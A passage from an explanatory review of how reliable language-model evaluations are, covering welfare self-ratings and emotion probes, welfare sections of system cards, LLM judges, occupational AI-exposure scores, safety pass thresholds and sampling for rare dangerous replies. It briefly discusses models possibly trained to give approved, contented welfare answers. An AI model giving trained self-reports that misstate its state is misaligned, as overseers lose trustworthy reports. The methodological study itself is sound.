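| Claude Opus 4 | 178 (5) | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 (4) | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 (7) | 213 | 194 | Refused | 253 | 236 |

Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed well. The means and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.92 for the original prompt, treating the four models as the subjects. If all the conditions except flowers are treated as equivalent forms, the absolute-agreement ICC of a single run falls to about 0.66. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but the drop in agreement is also clear in the individual scores. For example, the dialogue raised Sonnet 3.7's score by 43 points, more than six times the standard deviation across its repeats.

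Some of the changes were not strictly neutral. The dialogue was about two people who doubt themselves, and the instruction about cats gave the model a small role to play. But changes in format alone, such as using a code block, raised Opus 4's score by 16 to 26 points, even though format is unrelated to topics like purpose in life.

Tagliabue and Dung accept that the scale did not measure one stable state of welfare, but they point to two other kinds of consistency. The first is that answers within each condition were coherent, even though the model answered every item separately and half the items were reverse-worded. They counted a run as coherent if the answers varied little within at least four of the six parts of the scale. A model that replied "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would pass this test with no variation at all, and its total score would be 42 × 4 = 168. Three of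 the four original scores are within ten points of that. The individual answers behind those totals may have varied more, but a trained habit of neutrality could explain much of the coherence. Tagliabue and Dung also warn that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers.

Every change to the prompt raised the scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and all but one raised Hermes's. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio dial that jumps from one clear station to another when nudged. However, they compared every changed prompt with the same original. If the six prompts were interchangeable, the original would have the lowest or highest average one time in three, and all five changes would then seem to push scores in the same direction. Seeing this in two of four models is therefore not strong evidence of a coordinated shift.

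### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

If reports of feelings reflect an internal state, researchers can look for that state directly. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For wellbeing, they had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy or sad, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave a probe, which scores how "happy" the activations are at any point in a text. They built probes for the other three states in the same way. To check the probes, they shifted the activations in each probe's direction, and another model usually recognised the intended change in the replies.

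Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued, so no rating could influence a later one.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores of the preceding reply. After adjusting for changes over the conversation, a one-standard-deviation increase in the probe score was associated with an increase of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. The association was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, when the researchers measured the probe score after the question, just before the model wrote its rating.

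Two comparison questions help explain this. One asked the model how long its last reply was. Although this question doesn't mention feelings, it moved the probe scores as far as the questions about feelings did, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking for a rating disturbs the state the rating is supposed to measure, as can happen when people report an emotion. A more mundane explanation is that a model about to write a single digit has different activations from one about to write a sentence. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later probe scores may partly represent the rating itself, which would make the stronger link less informative.

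Either way, repeated ratings could agree with one another and still reveal little about the state before the question.

In the other comparison, the model rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. Its ratings of itself were almost as closely related to its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as to its ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), which is the model itself. For focus, they were more closely related to its ratings of the user. One would expect this if the self-ratings reflected the general tone of the conversation, though the moods of two speakers can also rise and fall together.

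The ratings were not specific to the right feeling either. Of the four probes, a rating was most closely related to its own in 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, where chance would give 8. A more sensitive test found that ratings were slightly more closely related to the correct probe than to the others.

The results are evidence against the ratings being purely scripted. Altering the activations along a probe's direction during the conversation and question moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. In the two models also tested with random directions, the probe's direction had a larger effect than every random one in only half the cases. Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better, but the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so this may not hold for leading commercial models.

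### Greedy, sampled and probability-weighted ratings

Martorell and Bianchi did not use the digit the model wrote. They took the probability of each digit and calculated the average:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1 in one conversation, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. At temperature 0 it would choose the most likely digit, 7, both times. A sampled digit could be 7 or 8 in either conversation. Only the probability-weighted averages, 7.1 and 7.4, show the difference without repeated sampling.

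The researchers compared all three methods on 32,000 answers. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the probe score after the question.

| State | Probability-weighted | Likeliest digit | Sampled digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Interest | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Impulsivity | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The weighted rating is the true score, so the drop from 0.44 to 0.31 implies, by the attenuation formula, that one sampled wellbeing rating has a reliability of roughly 0.5. Averaging many samples would recover most of the loss. But it could not strengthen the weak links with the state before the question, because those were calculated from weighted ratings, which contain no sampling error.

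### Welfare assessments in system cards

Anthropic includes welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports it publishes on the testing of new models. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a "streamlined" assessment of the model's sentiment towards its circumstances and its affect during training and deployment. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports at most moderate correlations between numerical ratings of sentiment and readings from emotion probes. Anthropic read the probes only after the question, so even those correlations may be weak evidence about the model's state beforehand.

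Such reports can depend heavily on context. Claude Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, at 41 percent, compared with 24 percent for an earlier Mythos model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the estimate fell to between 15 and 35 percent when the model had access to material including a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents. This drop of 6 to 26 points is comparable to the 17-point gap between the models, so comparing models means little unless they have all been given the same material.

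Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on a blog, calls this "stacking the deck". But a changed estimate does not necessarily indicate unreliability or pressure, because the documents may contain relevant evidence about how the model works. They may also show the model which answer its developer expects. Giving the model equally long documents that argue for the opposite view, or that are unrelated to welfare, would help separate these effects.

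Mowshowitz's broader objection is that a model may have learned approved answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* says that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to welfare questions "as if it has been trained on how to respond" to them. The cross-posted version warns against "testing and optimizing for vocalized welfare", because a developer who rewards contented answers may get better answers without better welfare. Even a perfect repeatability score would not rule out this trained-wording explanation. Mowshowitz bases the claim on the character of the replies, not on a record of the training, and says that nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what happened. Anthropic was investigating at the time.

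Anthropic's explanation for Opus 5's higher estimate is that the model thinks it could deserve moral consideration even without being conscious. Mowshowitz suspects that training discouraged the model from claiming consciousness and that it now expresses a similar view in another way. Both explanations predict the same stable answer, so comparing versions of the model from before and after the relevant training would be more informative than asking the finished model again.

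This doubt also applies to uncertain answers, because a developer can train a model to express uncertainty as easily as contentment. Claude Opus 4.8 is often unsure about the nature of its welfare, which Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, considers the right attitude. Mowshowitz also regards higher estimates of moral patienthood as a good sign, reasoning that models have reason to report being conscious, whether or not they are, and that those that don't must have been stopped. But models learn to write from people who describe their own feelings, so imitation could raise an estimate just as training could lower it. According to Tagliabue and Dung, if developers reward a model for denying feelings or for claiming to suffer, its reports are not evidence either way.

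## What unreliability does to an evaluation and how to design for it

How much damage an unreliable score does depends on how it is used. Random errors partly cancel when a researcher averages many scores, but they weaken correlations, and they can move a model's score over a safety threshold or let bad examples into a training set. A constant bias does not cancel in any of these uses.

### Comparing two models

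Suppose model X gives the better answer to 60 percent of questions, and a judge picks the wrong winner at random 14 percent of the time. X then wins 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57 percent of comparisons, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to about 14. X still comes out ahead on average, but the smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

Yagubyan calculates a "noise budget" from the judges' mean flip rate of 13.6 percent, which implies that about 14 verdicts on a 100-question benchmark will differ from the judge's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong. These 14 don't all favour the same model. If only two verdicts are possible, the number of wins would vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 3.4.

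In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how changes in a judge's verdicts affect whole rankings. Four judges at temperature 0 assessed ten models on three benchmarks, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5 percent of its pairwise verdicts, but its top group contained the same models in every run. Even so, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. That would leave the ranking uncertain even if the judge never changed a verdict. Two versions of Claude Sonnet were less consistent, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

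Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 results expected from the models' generations, product tiers and public rankings. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held for every judge.

A researcher can compare two models more precisely, without collecting more answers, by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. A hard question lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their averages must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

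### Correlating a score with an outcome

Economists use language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether employment or pay has changed more in the more exposed occupations. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same instructions and the same job tasks. Agreement between models was as low as 57 percent, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

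They then used the ratings in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in more and less exposed groups. The county-level estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's. Yin's article for the public, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), describes this as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains. That overstates the second result, because an insignificant positive estimate is also compatible with no effect or a small loss. Still, if a researcher had used only one of the models, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose.

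Purely random errors in the ratings pull an estimate towards zero without reversing it on average, so attenuation does not explain a change of sign. The sign can change if the errors are related to the outcome. For example, if one model overrates the exposure of office jobs, and office employment grew for reasons unrelated to AI, that model's ratings will make exposure appear to increase employment.

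In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied which changes matter most. Nine models from three companies rated 44 work tasks in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The table gives the consistency ICC, which ignores differences in overall level.

| What changed between ratings | One rating | Average of several |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 (5 ratings) |
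| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 (5) |
| Prompt wording | 0.845 | 0.956 (4) |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 | 0.963 (5) |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 | 0.897 (3) |
| Company | 0.756 | 0.903 (3) |

Exact repeats alone would have suggested a reliability of about 0.9 or more, but switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. Exposure levels were much less stable than rankings. The share of British jobs with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, so the researchers used only the ranks.

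The researchers ran each economic analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. In all nine runs, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in other occupations after 2022, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT. For online job vacancies, all nine runs at first gave a negative estimate. After the researchers adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, seven gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. Disagreement between models accounted for about 5 percent of the uncertainty in the pay estimate and 98 percent of the uncertainty in the adjusted vacancy estimate.

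Models sometimes agree more closely than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different exposure index and found correlations of 0.868 to 0.898 between three newer models' ratings of individual tasks. Since a researcher cannot know beforehand how much the choice of model matters, Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they also call the method circular because the technology under study supplies the measurements. Henseke and colleagues point out that models may share a bias if they learned from the same public discussion of AI. Averaging all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but it would not remove a shared bias.

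Being free to choose the model also makes it easier to get a desired result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which varying the model and prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31 percent of hypotheses. Deliberately choosing the model and prompt could have reversed the sign of 68 percent of the significant effects.

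### Passing a safety threshold

Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 2 percent of its replies are harmful, and the true rate is 1 percent. A judge that catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones will flag 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85 percent of replies, so the model fails. A judge that catches half of the harmful replies and never flags a harmless one would pass a model with a true rate of 3 percent, because it would flag only 1.5 percent of replies. Testing more replies would make both wrong decisions more likely.

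If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 1 percent. But if the false-positive rate is really 4 percent, the same flagged share implies a true rate of 2.2 percent, and the model should fail. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) therefore estimates both error rates from a small set of labelled replies and adjusts the pass mark for the uncertainty in those estimates. The labels are the main expense. People would have to label about 475 harmless replies to estimate a false-positive rate of 5 percent with a standard error of one point.

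Random error also makes it easier to get a passing result by repeating a test. If a model that should fail has a 30 percent chance of passing on any one run, it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one of five. A developer can prevent this by deciding the number of runs and how to combine their results before the first run.

### Filtering training data

Developers may use a judge to score candidate examples and then train a model only on the highest-scoring ones. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, and quality and error are both normally distributed, the true quality of the top-scoring tenth will average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a perfect judge.

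Averaging five scores per example raises this to 1.60. If candidates are plentiful, the developer can do better by scoring five times as many once each and keeping the top fiftieth, which gives 1.71. But stricter selection also strengthens the effect of any bias. If the judge prefers long answers, the training set will contain more of them and the new model will tend to write longer answers. Consistent errors like this give the model a pattern to learn, while random errors dilute the training set with weaker examples. If the same judge then evaluates the new model, the score may rise even if the answers are no better.

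### How many repeats a verdict needs

If each call to a judge independently gives its usual verdict with probability p, and there are two possible verdicts, the probability that most of n calls give it is

P = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where n is odd and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls from n.

| One call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
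| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

In Yagubyan's data, one call matched the most common verdict of 50 calls 86.6 percent of the time on average. It took about 3 calls to reach 90 percent and 11 to reach 95. If the chance had been 86.6 percent for every question, 3 calls would have been enough for 95 percent, but the questions differed so much that the average rose more slowly. Questions with flip rates below 10 percent reached 95 percent with 3 calls, while the others needed 15 calls to reach 90 percent and were still below 95 percent at 50. For such close pairs, reporting the split between verdicts is more informative than making more calls to pick a winner.

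Yagubyan recommends at least 10 calls per comparison, 20 for published results and 50 for decisions about releasing a model. The first two recommendations specify temperature 0, but they are based on figures from calls at temperature 1. Repeats at temperature 0 are often near-copies, so ten of them provide less information than ten at temperature 1. To reduce the number of calls, Yagubyan also suggests making 5 to 10 per comparison, then 20 to 50 only for comparisons that turn out to be close.

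A majority vote over repeated calls helps only if the judge's usual verdict is right. If a bias makes the judge pick the better answer in only 40 percent of calls, a majority of 11 calls will pick it 25 percent of the time. With enough calls, the majority would almost always be wrong. Two calls with the answers in opposite orders take the same compute as two identical calls and can also expose a position bias.

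### Dividing calls among items, wordings and judges

When a researcher wants an average score, new test items usually help more than repeats. With N items and K repeats of each,

variance of the average = (variance between items + variance between repeats / K) / N

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance is 0.083 between questions and 0.167 between repeated answers to the same question. One answer to each of 500 questions gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Ten answers to each reduce it to 1.4 points, but using the same 5,000 calls to ask 5,000 different questions once each reduces it to 0.7.

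Repeats are useful when new questions are expensive or unavailable, as with a fixed benchmark. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually adds more uncertainty to the difference between the models than the choice of questions does. Evan Miller (2024) gives a rule for how many repeats to run: repeat each question until the variance between repeats, divided by the number of repeats, is far smaller than the variance between questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) applies this rule by running 100 questions ten times each to estimate both variances.

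A fixed budget of calls has to be divided among judges and wordings. Suppose a researcher can make 600 calls, and the judges score replies from 1 to 10. The variance is 4 between items, 0.3 between judges in overall severity, 0.05 between wordings, 1 from judges' disagreements about particular items, and 1 between repeats.

| How the 600 calls are used | Standard error for these judges and wordings only | Standard error for similar judges and wordings too |
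|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 wording, 1 judge, 3 repeats | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 600 items, 1 wording, 1 judge | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 200 items, 1 wording, 3 judges | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 600 items divided among 2 wordings and 3 judges | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Repeats are the worst use of the calls in both columns. Tripling the number of items helps if the claim concerns only one judge, but it hardly helps if the claim should hold for other judges. In a comparison of two models, a judge's overall severity affects both scores equally and cancels out, so a second judge is useful mainly for finding cases where judges favour different models.

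Messing estimated such variances for two real benchmarks. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 44 percent of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items another 17 percent. Repeats contributed less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which has an answer key instead of a judge, differences between items made up 80 percent. For AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

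Error bars that leave out variation across judges and wordings become more misleading as a benchmark grows, because they narrow around the score from one arbitrary choice of judge and wording. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the confidence intervals should have been about two to three times as wide.

Wording alone contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance on AILuminate, but in *AgentJudgeBench* the prompt's format changed scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model. The results do not conflict, since Messing's wordings all kept the same rubric and answer format, but they do mean that a researcher needs a pilot to find out which source of error matters in a particular evaluation. Every judge in the pilot should score the same items with every wording, and at least some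 calls should be repeated. Without repeats, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a researcher cannot separate lasting disagreements about particular items from random noise.

### Rare answers

If a model gives a dangerous reply to 1 percent of identical requests, 100 samples will miss it 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent of the time. When n independent samples contain no dangerous reply, the highest rate p still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

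(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 samples without a single failure. A service that answers a million such requests a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous replies daily.

The bound is valid only for the kind of request the researcher sampled. Testing 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 replies but only 30 prompts. If 10 percent of all such prompts always produced a dangerous reply, a random sample of 30 would include none of them 4 percent of the time. The upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts is therefore about 10 percent (3/30), not 0.1 percent (3/3,000).

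Repeating a prompt exactly can reveal rare answers to it, and varying the prompt can reveal rare situations in which the model fails. Repeats at temperature 0 are unsuitable for finding rare answers because they normally produce only the most likely one. An imperfect judge also weakens the bound on the rate of dangerous replies. If the judge catches 80 percent of them, finding none in n samples limits the true rate to about 3/(0.8n).

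### Average, spread or worst case

The average failure rate is a suitable measure for minor harms that add up over many uses, such as giving the wrong opening hours. But it does not show who encounters the failures. A model that fails 2 percent of the time on every prompt has the same average as one that always fails on 2 percent of prompts. Anyone who sends one of those prompts to the second model will get a bad reply every time. When failures may be concentrated in some prompts, languages or groups of users, a test should also report how the failure rate varies across them.

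The worst case matters when one reply can do serious harm, especially if an attacker can keep trying. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Because the worst result depends on the number of attempts, a report should state that number and use the same one for every model it compares. More attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, it will flag at least one reply for nearly 10 percent of prompts whose ten replies are all harmless. People should therefore check flagged replies before a developer treats them as failures.

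### Error bars and checks on the judge

Miller (2024) showed how to put error bars on evaluation results, and later researchers have extended the approach to more sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also tests whether the method finds effects that do not exist by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

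These analyses need few or no extra calls. Ayyagari proposes running each judge at least five times, reporting results from more than one judge, and stating which neighbouring models the ranking cannot separate. Five runs of one judge measure only that judge's noise, so the error bars also have to include uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for model judges:

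1. Report a chance-corrected measure, such as Cohen's kappa, alongside percentage agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system does not return stored replies.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

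The protocol takes little work because public benchmarks already include labels, and it would have caught the study's consistent but biased judges. However, the position-bias limit is loose: without ties, a bias of 0.10 means that the share of pairs in which the judge always picks the first answer can exceed the share in which it always picks the second by 20 percentage points. The measure also misses order effects that favour both positions equally, so the reversal rate is worth reporting too. Kappa also has a weakness when one label is rare, so a safety test should also report how many harmful replies the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

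Good results on two public benchmarks do not show that a judge works on a company's own task, particularly since Norman and colleagues found that judges' rankings changed between benchmarks. Testing that requires human labels for the task, which can be expensive. *Metric Match* cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists. Its method picks a subset of items for people to label, on which model judges agree with one another about as much as they do on the full set. This required 32.5 percent fewer labels than random selection. The estimates may be biased, though, if agreement between models is a poor guide to agreement with people.

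### Pilots, versions and private servers

A pilot is most useful before a researcher sets the pass threshold. Zhu and Zhang, whose study failed both of its own reliability thresholds, recommend first measuring the judge's noise and the typical gaps between items, then simulating how often the planned test would pass, and only then setting the threshold. They estimate that such a pilot takes about 1,000 calls. One risk is that a researcher will lower the threshold to whatever the judge can meet. For a safety test, the acceptable failure rate should be based on the harm involved, and the pilot should determine only whether the planned test can measure that rate.

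Recording the exact model version, settings and date takes almost no effort. It lets readers see that two studies used different models, but it does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the older one became unavailable during the study. Recording the version also does not show that a judge behaved the same way throughout. Researchers can check this by saving the raw replies and resending a fixed set of requests at intervals.

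Running an open model on a private server prevents a provider from changing or withdrawing it. But researchers have to pay for hardware and maintenance, and they cannot use models whose weights are unavailable. Heavy traffic made Zhu and Zhang's private server about as inconsistent as the commercial services, so researchers need to test their own server's consistency under the load the evaluation will create.

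### When consistency hides uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer every time, which would improve many of the reliability figures above. But variation between answers can be a useful warning. If a model answers "yes" in six of ten conversations and "no" in four, a user who sees all ten knows not to rely on either answer. Training the model to answer "yes" every time removes that warning, though the model knows no more than before. Messing points out that setting the temperature to 0 hides uncertainty in the same way.

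The objection is weaker when the inconsistency comes from something irrelevant, such as the order of two options. A model loses no useful information by ignoring that order. Someone who asks only once also cannot see the variation and may be better off with a stable answer.

A model can be consistent and still express uncertainty by stating the same probability each time. The Brier score rewards this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24 if it always states 60 percent and 0.40 if it always states 100 percent. Both versions would be perfectly repeatable, so a developer who trains for consistency also needs to measure accuracy and stated confidence.
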